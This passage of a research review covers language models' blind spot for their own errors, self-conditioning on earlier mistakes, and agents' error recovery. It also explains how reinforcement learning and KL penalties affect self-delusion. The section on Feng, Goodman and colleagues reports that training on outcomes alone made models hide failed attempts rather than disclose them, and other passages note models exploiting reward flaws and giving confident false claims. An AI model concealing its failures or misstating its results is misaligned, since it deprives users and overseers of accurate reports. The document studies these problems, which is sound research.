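Appending the word "Wait" to the incorrect answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The table shows the percentage accuracy when the error was in the model's own answer.

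| Model | As is | With "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |

For the Qwen3 models, the first and last columns come from the same weights run in two modes. In thinking mode the model writes a chain of thought, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly. Those weights had been through reinforcement learning, but the blind spot remained in non-thinking mode.

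Tsui attributes the blind spot to the data that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. In five common datasets, the median example contains none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contain 30 and 170 of these words. Low-rank fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than maths, but the improvement extended to maths problems.

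This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from low-rank fine-tuning. The starting models probably explain the difference. Theirs was trained only on error-free synthetic solutions, so it had to learn correction from scratch. Llama was trained on a great deal of human text, in which "wait" usually comes before a second look, and needed only a little fine-tuning to use what it had learned. Even so, the fine-tuned Llama reached the right answer only 23% of the time on other language models' errors.

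A smaller experiment supports the view that the models already had this ability. Tsui measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between processing an error in a user message and processing one in its own answer. Tsui then shifted the activity towards the user-message pattern while the model processed an error in its own answer. Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected themselves more often as a result. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

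The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which shows they could have corrected those errors. They may have been unable to correct the rest, which is consistent with the gap that Wu and colleagues found between inserted errors and real ones.

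### Self-conditioning

An uncorrected error stays in the context, where it may lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this tendency with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At every turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −20, the right reply is 37.

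All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it had to answer directly. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counts as correct if the model updates the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. Errors carried over from earlier totals therefore can't explain the fall by themselves.

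The two remaining explanations for the decline in accuracy were the growing length of the context and the errors in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any decline from the first turn had to come from length. If accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, the additional decline would be due to self-conditioning.

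Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the history grew longer and as the share of errors in it rose. Larger model size reduced only the first effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were close to perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained more errors. The researchers suggest that a larger model is better at continuing whatever pattern its context contains, including a pattern of mistakes.

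The Qwen3 models in thinking mode didn't self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier reply was wrong.

Asking for a check at each turn was less effective. Sinha and colleagues told the models to verify the last total, and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models reasoning step by step did better in the early turns, but the checks used up their context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks, which are longer calculations than the step they check.

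### One wrong number, carried forward

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) studied a different way that an earlier error can cause harm. Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking mode, processed a ledger one record at a time. For each record, it copied a code, added two numbers and wrote a counter that went up by 1. Without intervention, it made no counter errors in 8,000 steps.

At about step 100, Serval changed one of the model's earlier lines so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never returned to the correct count. When each later message began with the true value, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

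The model kept adding 1 correctly after its mistake, so this isn't self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' sense. Their measure would record one bad step followed by good ones. The ledger's rules also gave the model good reason to rely on its last line. A model can therefore execute every later step correctly without recovering from an earlier error, so a low rate of new errors doesn't show that it has repaired the old ones.

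Irrelevant text also disrupted the counter. When a block of unrelated prose and codes came before each record, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs on each of two machines, and on one of them 63% of all lines had a wrong number. Sums and copied codes were affected much less, if at all. A list of the codes already seen reduced failures to recognise repeated records, but it also made the counter go wrong in every run.

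Serval then tested whether a reminder could protect the counter from the irrelevant block over 200 steps. The counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without a reminder and in none when the true value appeared before every record. Neutral text of the same length didn't help, and the counter failed in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of 15 runs that received one, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered but relapsed, and five never recovered. The reminders came from a program that had the correct value, which an agent in use may not have.

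### Training or hidden reasoning

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for why thinking removed self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the cause may be that a program deletes each turn's chain of thought before the next turn begins. The model could still see its earlier wrong totals but not the reasoning behind them, so it worked out each turn afresh, and its written reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers.

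The experiments vary several things at once:

| Setting | Reasons before answering? | Earlier reasoning visible? | Effect of earlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and Gemma3, direct answers | No | There is none | Accuracy falls |
| Gemma3, chain of thought on request | Yes | Yes, written by a program | Accuracy falls |
| Qwen3, thinking mode | Yes | No | No effect found |

The second row shows that thinking aloud isn't sufficient. Earlier reinforcement learning isn't sufficient either, because the Qwen3 weights used in the third row also self-condition when the model answers directly. The third row differs from the second in both training and visibility, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two matters.

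Removing older turns from a model's context can help without any training. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues limited its context to the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the last few turns contain everything the model needs, but it would work badly for an agent that still needs an instruction from an hour earlier.

They also tried removing the earlier reasoning from conversations with models that reason only on request. Those models then copied the format of the history and stopped reasoning. Training and hiding the earlier reasoning may therefore depend on each other. Perhaps reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason afresh at each turn even when the history contains only bare answers, and hiding the earlier reasoning keeps the new reasoning independent of it. Two more runs would help to separate these effects: a thinking model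 that can see all its earlier reasoning, mistakes included, and an ordinary model that has to reason at each turn without seeing any.

### How often agents recover

Evidence from agents is less controlled but more realistic. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake until the task failed. These figures are rough, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the step is too hard for it.

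In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' recoveries as well as their failures. They collected 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or moved between desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It recognised the problem one step later and had reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

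The agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 repaired 60.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. GPT-5 repaired 32.8%, but this figure isn't comparable because GPT-5 worked on different tasks through different software. The models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning, and the study doesn't show why they learned to recover.

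The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one took 78. In 172 cases, the annotators could not find a point where the agent recognised the error. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that keeps switching between two product pages, then simply chooses the right product.

Of the 727 runs that contained errors, agents completed the task in:

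- 60.0% when they repaired every error
- 20.6% when they repaired none
- 18.0% when they repaired some

Duan and colleagues observed the runs without intervening, so their figures show a correlation and don't establish that full repair triples the chance of success. Errors are easier to repair in easy tasks, which are also easier to finish, so the same gap could appear even if the repairs contributed little. Stopping a run early leaves both its last error unrepaired and its task unfinished. Some errors also block the task outright, so completing the task is itself evidence of a repair.

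Another explanation for the low figure for partial repair is that a run needs at least two errors to fall into that group, whereas one is enough for the others. Agents in that group probably faced harder tasks or were doing worse in general, which could hide a benefit from their repairs. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to correct the error in a random half of runs that have just gone wrong, then compare the results of the two halves.

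The same caution applies to evidence that agents learn within a run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They may have reused what worked, but the same-type errors were also of a kind they had already shown they could fix.

### Repairing an error and admitting it

A model can tell the user about an error it can't repair, and an agent can correct a mistake without mentioning it. Outcome-based training rewards a repair because it turns a wrong answer into a right one, but a wrong answer earns zero whether the model admits the error at the end or confidently makes a false claim.

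In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still disclose failure when trained on outcome rewards. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to report when its Countdown solution had failed, then trained it with GRPO on correctness alone. They repeated the reinforcement learning 20 times with different random seeds. They measured disclosure as the share of completed but failed attempts in which the model admits the failure.

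Across the 20 runs, the final share of puzzles solved ranged from 34.0% to 49.0%, while the final rate of disclosing failure ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. Disclosure averaged 62.8%, compared with 67.7% before reinforcement learning, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. Training therefore made honesty about failure hard to predict rather than steadily eroding it, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the large differences in disclosure between models.

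Very small causes produced large differences in disclosure. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which alters rounding but not the training objective, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. When they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point, disclosure ended between 11.2% and 88.0%, the widest spread among eight such tests.

Admissions may decline partly because of how GRPO calculates advantage. They appear only in failed answers, so they receive a negative advantage in any group with both right and wrong answers. Feng and colleagues found a negative advantage in all 517 relevant groups. Shielding admissions from the penalty raised disclosure by an average of 19 percentage points across three pairs of runs. But runs still differed widely when the penalty for failure was removed entirely, so the penalty doesn't explain those differences.

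Weak constraint explains more of the drift in how often the model confesses. The researchers trained the model to write "Thanks for the question" in some answers, with no rule about when, and after reinforcement learning the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. The reward for correct sums doesn't depend on whether the model thanks people or confesses, so either habit can drift.

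Inserting a message that a checker had found the answer wrong did not make the model report its failure more consistently. Inserting the blank line that came before reports in the training data did, because the model had learned to write reports at that point. A model that doesn't report an error may therefore still have detected it.

Feng and colleagues reduced the spread with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the right format. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of disclosure across runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points, but the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points, and the solve rate rose by about 7 points. Smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models showed no comparable instability even without the penalty.

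Rewarding a model directly for admitting failures can also work. In programming tests, however, this could restore the habit only while the model still sometimes admitted a failure, because the reward could not reinforce admissions that no longer appeared in its sampled answers.

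## Does on-policy reinforcement learning remove the conditions for self-delusion?

A model cannot admit an error it has not detected, and it does not detect one when it treats its own guess as fact. Douglas and colleagues argue that further training on the model's own actions removes the cause of this mistake. On-policy reinforcement learning trains a model this way, so it should remove self-delusion as a side effect. Whether it does depends on which attempts are used in training, what is rewarded, and how tightly the KL penalty limits changes to the model.

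### Playing without the expert's knowledge

In the prize-or-frog problem, the expert's choice reveals where the prize is because the expert knew before choosing. A model that plays the game itself has no such knowledge. It draws its action a from π(a | h), where h is the history it can see, so the prize's location θ can't influence the choice except through h. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | h, a) = P(θ | h) × π(a | h) / π(a | h) = P(θ | h)

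In records of the model's own games, conditioning on the action gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention, so a network can learn the right probabilities by ordinary prediction, without labels showing who acted. If the model plays 1,000 games by guessing, about 500 of the boxes it opens contain a prize, and the network learns a probability of ½ instead of the 1 it learned from the expert's records.

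Douglas and colleagues prove this in a more general form. If o is the outcome, a model trained on the expert's games learns

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ) × P(a | θ) / P(a)

In the model's own games, P(a | θ) equals P(a), so the last factor is 1 and the sum is the correct probability for a player who can't see θ. This requires the environment to draw θ independently of the model's action and the records to show what happened, but nobody has to reveal θ. Model-written text in a web corpus usually fails the second requirement because it contains the model's guesses without their results.

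This argument doesn't require on-policy data. An older version of the model, or a program that opens boxes at random, has no more information about θ than the current model, so its games give the same probabilities. On-policy data help with distribution shift because they cover the situations the current model gets into, but self-delusion depends on whether the player had information about θ. If 90% of the games come from the expert and 10% from the model, a network that can't tell them apart learns that an opened box holds a prize 95% of the time.

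Reinforcement learning also uses the outcomes to choose actions. The average reward for an action in the model's own games is Σ_θ P(θ | h) r(θ, a), which weights each possible location θ by its probability given what the model could know at the time. An action that makes sense only for someone who knows θ has a low average reward, so training makes it less likely.

Leo Gao's essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) describes how on-policy reinforcement learning could correct overconfidence. In one example, a calculator is available for a small fee. A person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely pays, and a model that imitates this person pays equally rarely, even if its own arithmetic is much worse. If the fee were 0.05 and a right answer were worth 1, a person who is right 99% of the time would lose by paying, but a model that is right 70% of the time would gain 0.25 on average.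 Rewards on the model's own answers can teach it to pay. The person in this example has more skill than the model but no hidden information, and Gao argues that a gap in skill causes exactly the same problem as a gap in information.

### The padlock test

Douglas and colleagues tested their claim on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when they all match a secret code. Ten positions of the code never change. The other five vary from game to game, and only the expert knows them, so the expert never needs more than 15 flips.

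A three-layer transformer first learned to predict the expert's games. It then played its own games, and a program labelled a game as a failure if the transformer didn't find the code. The transformer also trained on these games, again by next-token prediction. For comparison, another transformer trained only on games with random moves.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
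| Expert's games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert's games, then the model's own | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | – | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock opens and the correct probability. After training on the expert's games, the model assigns a high probability to the lock opening once it has flipped the last few switches, because the lock always opened at that point in the expert's games. Training the model on its own games cut the measure to about an eighth of its starting value.

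The share of locks opened hardly changed. The unrounded percentages correspond to 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games, and chance alone could produce that difference. Knowing that the lock is probably still shut helps only if the player keeps trying combinations. The paper's appendix predicts that the retrained model will do so, but these figures are little evidence that it does.

The paper's main text describes the lock as having five hidden switches, but the appendix explains the delusion measure on a smaller lock with three fixed and three hidden switches. Flipping five switches one after another tries 6 of the 32 possible settings and would open the lock 19% of the time. With three hidden switches, it would try 4 of 8 and open the lock 50% of the time. The success rates therefore fit five hidden switches, but the delusion figures could come from either version.

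The test is indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Douglas and colleagues retrained with supervised learning on labelled games, without policy-gradient updates such as GRPO's. The latent state in their formal setting lasts a single step, and they suggest trying full-scale language models next.

### When training discards the failures

The independence argument assumes that every game stays in the data. Several methods, including STaR and the procedures that build recovery data from a model's own attempts, keep only the successes. If the model plays 1,000 prize-or-frog games by guessing, such a method keeps the roughly 500 in which it opened the box with the prize. These records are indistinguishable from the expert's, so a network that learns to predict outcomes from them again predicts a prize with certainty.

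In formal terms, the model chose without seeing θ, but the filter saw the result, and the result depended on both. Within the kept games,

P(θ | a, success) ∝ P(θ) × P(success | θ, a)

The last term links the action to the latent variable, much as P(a | θ) does in the expert's records. When results are noisy, the link is weaker but still present. In the five-armed bandit, if a filter keeps only rewarded pulls, the pulled arm is the best one in 43% of the remaining records, compared with 60% of the expert's records. The correct probability before seeing the result is 20%.

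An extra decision shows how this affects behaviour. Suppose the player can stake or pass after choosing a box but before opening it. A stake pays +1 if the box holds the prize and −2 if it holds the frog, and a pass pays 0. The expert always stakes. A model that can't see the prize loses an average of 0.5 per stake, so it should always pass, but imitation has taught it to stake 99% of the time.

In 1,000 of its games, the model makes 495 winning stakes, 495 losing stakes and 10 passes. What it learns next depends on how the program treats them:

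| Games used for training | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Only those that made a profit | To stake every time |
| Only those that did not lose | To pass 2% of the time |
| All of them, weighted by reward | That passing is worth 0.5 more than staking |

A filter that removes only the losses does work eventually, because each new round of play and filtering doubles the odds of passing. After seven rounds, the model passes more than half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that, for a single decision with a win-or-lose result, an action's probability after k rounds is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by its success rate to the power k. But a filter depends only on whether a game succeeded, so it can't account for a lost stake being twice as large as the gain from a won one.

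Keeping the failures and labelling them, as in the padlock test, also creates a problem. The label comes at the start of the game, and the user sets it to "success" to get good play. In the recorded games with that label, every box held a prize. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a model that conditions on the goal draws a false conclusion about θ from it.

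Algorithms such as GRPO avoid this problem because a failed attempt lowers the probability of whatever the model did in it. The difference matters less for maths problems, at least for self-delusion, because the problem states everything the solver needs, so there is no hidden fact that filtering could link to the answer.

### Correct actions and false statements

Reinforcement learning changes an output only if the reward depends on it. Suppose the model writes "The prize is in this box" before opening a box in each of eight games, and finds the prize in four of them. The sentence's advantages total +4 from the wins and −4 from the losses, which cancel, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. The model can keep making a claim that is false half the time without losing any reward.

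The reward does depend on the sentence if the sentence affects a later decision. If the model usually stakes after writing the sentence and passes otherwise, games that contain it earn less, and training makes it rarer. The model could equally learn to write the sentence and then pass. Both solutions earn the maximum reward, so the reward can't determine which one the model learns.

Experiments confirm that a model can work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to play a bandit using the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each arm by adding a bonus for having had few pulls to its average reward, then picks the arm with the highest score. The model's written calculations identified the right arm 87% of the time. When the calculation was correct, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose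 the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, move through a small grid to collect a key and open a door. Probes estimated the model's believed position from its internal activity, and a second model estimated how much gpt-oss-20b valued each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value lost when the model does not take the best action for its estimated belief.

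Reasoning before each move reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. Over the same stretch of text, the probes' accuracy at reading the model's exact location fell from 35% to 13%. The model's actions therefore became more consistent with its apparent beliefs, while those beliefs became less precise. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

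These numbers depend on the estimated values, which predicted only 45% of the model's moves in positions left out of the fitting, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The grid also doesn't test self-delusion, because the model saw the whole map and none of its earlier moves. It does show that when a model's actions improve, this is weak evidence that its beliefs have improved.

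A reward can also depend directly on a belief. Suppose the model states a probability p that its box holds the prize, then loses (1 − p)² if the box holds it and p² if it doesn't. Stating 1 loses 0.5 on average, while stating ½ loses 0.25, the smallest possible average loss. Training on this reward would correct the model's stated belief even if no later action depended on it.

Training a model to predict observations has a similar effect. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns, partly through reinforcement learning, to simulate an agent's environment by predicting what the agent will see next. It reasons before each prediction and sometimes stops with "Wait!" to revise it. When it simulates a search engine, it has the answer the agent is looking for and checks that its invented results don't reveal it. It thus tracks the hidden answer separately from the information the agent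 has. But it does this for another agent, so the results don't show whether an agent trained this way would stop relying on its own guesses.

### How far the KL penalty lets the model move

Even when the reward favours the right action, a KL penalty pulls the model back towards its imitation-trained starting point. The penalised objective for a single decision is

Σ_a π(a) r(a) − β Σ_a π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

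where r(a) is the average reward for action a. The policy that maximises it is

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*.

The stake-or-pass game shows what this can mean for an overconfident model. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Staking has an average reward of −0.5, passing has 0, and the reference model passes 1% of the time. The odds of passing at the optimum are then

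(0.01 / 0.99) × exp(0.5/β)

| β | exp(0.5/β) | Share of passes at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | over 99% |

With β at 0.5, the model still stakes 97% of the time however long it trains, although all its practice games came from its own play. The independence argument holds in full here. The training data contain the correct average rewards, but the objective penalizes moving away from the reference more than losing the stakes.

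Switching completely from 1% to 100% passes incurs a penalty of β × log 100, or about 4.6β, and gains about 0.5. The two are equal when β is near 0.11, and at that value the optimal policy passes half the time. Imitating an expert who never hesitates produces a more confident starting model, which lowers this value. If the starting model passes only once in 10,000 games, then with β at 0.1 the trained model passes in 1.5% of games instead of 60%, and β has to fall to about 0.054 before it passes half the time.

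Sampling is a separate obstacle, as it is for any rare behaviour. If the model passes once in 10,000 games, only about 0.08% of groups of eight games contain a pass to reinforce, so it hardly matters what the optimal policy would do. If the reference model gives passing zero probability, no value of β will produce it.

Reducing β makes it easier for a model to earn a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward, which is partly why developers use the penalty. Gao points out that the standard penalty is the same for fixing overconfidence as for any other change, and expects that adjusting β alone won't be enough. Gao suggests looking for a different measure of distance that penalizes corrections to confidence lightly and other changes heavily, but doesn't give one.

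The values of β in the table don't transfer directly to real training, since only the ratio of reward to β matters and developers scale their rewards differently. Schmied and colleagues used a β of 0.05 with normalised rewards, and other bandit experiments have left out the penalty.

### Bandits after reinforcement learning

Bandit tasks come closest to a direct test, because the model has to decide how much its own earlier choices count as evidence. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma2 2B tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in its context. Schmied and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning, using rewards from bandit tasks, and then measured this copying again. The share of copied choices fell from 70% to 35% when the last action appeared up to 10 extra times in the context, but copying remained elevated when it appeared many more times.

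The length of the training games may explain that limit. Each game lasted 50 pulls, while the test repeated an action up to 100 times, so the longest test histories were longer than any in training. If so, reinforcement learning corrected the habit in contexts like those the model was trained on. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and a strong general tendency to copy repeated text could produce the same pattern.

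Exploration also improved, though less, with the model trying 12% more of the available arms after 30,000 updates. A bonus of +1 for each untried arm raised coverage during training from 50% to 70%, so the ordinary reward evidently gave the model too little reason to collect information. Written reasoning also helped, since a model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that could reason before acting.

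In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how trained models play long games. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on games of 50 pulls, without a KL penalty, and tested them on 64 games of 300 pulls. One version learned from the bandit's own rewards, another learned from a less noisy reward based on each arm's true average, and a third earned a reward whenever it chose the same arm as UCB. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter model on five arms. The last column counts the games in which the player never pulled the best arm again after round 150.

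| Player | Pulls on the best arm | Games that abandoned it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0 of 64 |
| Supervised training on UCB's games | 81.3% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewards from the bandit | 79.8% | 3 of 64 |
| Rewards based on true averages | 81.1% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewards for matching UCB | 85.7% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 80.6% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 0 of 64 |
| Always the best average so far | 71.7% | 16 of 64 |

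All the trained models played much better on average than the untrained model, but a few of their games ended in a permanent mistake that the untrained model never made. The distribution of results also supports this, because trained models tended to pull the best arm either nearly always or hardly ever, while the untrained model's results clustered around the middle. Differences of three or four games are too small to rank the training methods.

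The model's written reasoning suggests a possible explanation other than self-delusion. When trained to match UCB, the model settled on a slightly different formula, which it cited in 98% of its answers. UCB's bonus for an arm is C√(log t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times that arm has been pulled, and C is a constant. The model replaced t with N + 1. With C at 0.5, UCB's bonus for an arm with two pulls rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37, so two unlucky pulls can rule out the best arm permanently.

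Chen and colleagues showed the model only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. This left the model no sequence of actions to copy, although it could still tell from the counts which arms it had favoured. Their results suggest that a model can interpret its evidence reasonably well and still stop exploring too soon, so removing self-delusion doesn't guarantee good exploration.

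Supervised training did well in both sets of experiments, as the theory predicts. UCB chooses arms using only the pulls and rewards, which are also available to the student, and no latent variable. A model can therefore imitate it without learning to draw false conclusions from its own choices.

Neither study separates self-delusion from plain copying, because avoiding low-reward arms earns more reward whichever of them caused the problem. An experimenter could separate them with two tests. The first would show a model the same history with two different introductions, one stating that an expert who knew the best arm had made the pulls, and the other that the model had made them itself. After five unrewarded pulls of one arm in Ortega and colleagues' bandit, the model should conclude that the arm has an 89% chance of being best under the first introduction and a 0.1% chance under the second.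 A model that merely copies would respond the same way to both introductions, and so would a model that mistakes its own pulls for an expert's. The second test would tell these two apart by using a bandit whose best arm gives a reward 95% of the time and the others 5%, and giving the model those figures. In that bandit, an unrewarded pull is stronger evidence against an arm than an expert's choice is for it, so a model that reads the pulls as an expert's would drop the arm after five unrewarded pulls, while a copier would keep pulling it. Running both tests before and after reinforcement learning would show which fault the training had removed.

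### What each method does to the four conditions

The table shows how far each of the four conditions for self-delusion still holds after training, for a task where all four held at the start.

| Method | Training actions reflect hidden knowledge | Model can't see the hidden fact | Model reads its output as an expert's | Observations leave it open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
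| Deletion that restores the context | Yes | Yes | Not the deleted text | Yes |
| Deletion that leaves the text visible | Yes | Yes | Less for rejected text | Yes |
| Teacher who sees the fact | Yes, in the teacher's answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Teacher who doesn't see it | Often | Unless it learns to look | Often | Unless it learns to test |
| Training on successes only | Yes, through the filter | Unless it learns to look | Yes | Unless it learns to test |
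| Reinforcement learning on all attempts | No | Unless it learns to look | Not where reward depends on it | Unless it learns to test |

Error injection trains the model on wrong steps that carry no evidence about what an expert knew, but a correction follows each of these steps, whereas the model's own guesses come without one. A teacher that sees the hidden fact teaches the model to discount those guesses but doesn't teach it to look the fact up. If the teacher doesn't see the fact, it may pass on its own delusion, although a teacher that looks things up can teach the student to do the same.

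Deleting a wrong claim from the context keeps it from misleading anyone, but the model needs some sign that the claim is wrong. If it believes the claim, it has no reason to delete it. Suppose a fast-food assistant guesses one of ten dishes, deletes half of its guesses at random, and guesses again after each deletion. The guess it keeps is still right only 10% of the time, and the model treats it as a fact.

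When there is a sign of an error, deletion can remove too much, because the model still needs its own words to interpret a reply. If a program deletes the model's statement, a customer's "No, it's the other one" refers to text that is no longer in the model's context.

A program can also delete the wrong part of the record. Suppose an assistant looks up the menu, tells the customer that tacos are on it, and then loses the lookup from its context. Its statement to the customer remains, and is now evidence about the menu. If 80% of such statements follow a lookup and the rest are guesses that are right 10% of the time, the assistant should give each statement an 82% chance of being true. Training on its own conversations, with the same deletions and a reward that depends on the menu, would teach it that probability, but a rule telling it to ignore everything it has said would not.

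Reinforcement learning on all attempts removes the expert's hidden knowledge from the training games and can also change what the model sees. A model that sometimes checks the menu, opens a file or runs a test gets more reward when it does, so training makes these actions more common. This requires that the checking action is available, takes little enough effort and already appears in some of the model's attempts. Without such an action, reinforcement learning can at best teach the model to treat its guesses as uncertain.

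### Beyond the training tasks

Much of the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models uses maths and programming problems, which state what the solver needs. A model can learn from them to check a sum, but the reward never depends on a hidden fact, so the model gets no direct practice in discounting its own factual claims. That practice requires tasks where the reward depends on a fact that the model can't see and that changes between attempts. If every simulated restaurant served tacos, for example, the model would learn that answer rather than learn to discount its guesses.

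The source of the reward also matters. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences improves assistants partly by reducing self-delusion. But their proof requires real feedback about outcomes, and a human rater may know no more than the model. If the rater can't see the menu either, a false claim about cheeseburgers gets the same reward as a true one. If raters also prefer confident answers, training makes unfounded claims more common.

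The evidence on transfer covers only tasks similar to those used in training. The models in *When Greedy Wins* kept their advantage in games six times as long as those in training, and they did reasonably well when the kind of reward changed. However, some versions trained on the environment's rewards became less reliable in their worst games. Neither that study nor the one by Schmied and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to discount its own bandit pulls would also discount its own guess about who wrote a paper.

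Transfer may be only partial, because statements in pretraining text usually come from people who know something, and a model that stopped treating them as evidence would be worse at reading. Reinforcement learning therefore has to teach the model a different rule for its own words and where that rule applies. Chat formats help by marking each turn as the user's or the model's, a source label that ordinary text lacks.

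The label can no longer be relied on to show who wrote a text once the text is copied into another context. A user may paste the model's earlier draft into a new conversation, where it is marked as the user's words. One agent may write a guess into a report that a second agent reads as an observation. The second agent didn't choose those words, so what it learned about its own actions doesn't apply to them, and it learned from pretraining that whoever wrote the report had probably checked the claim.
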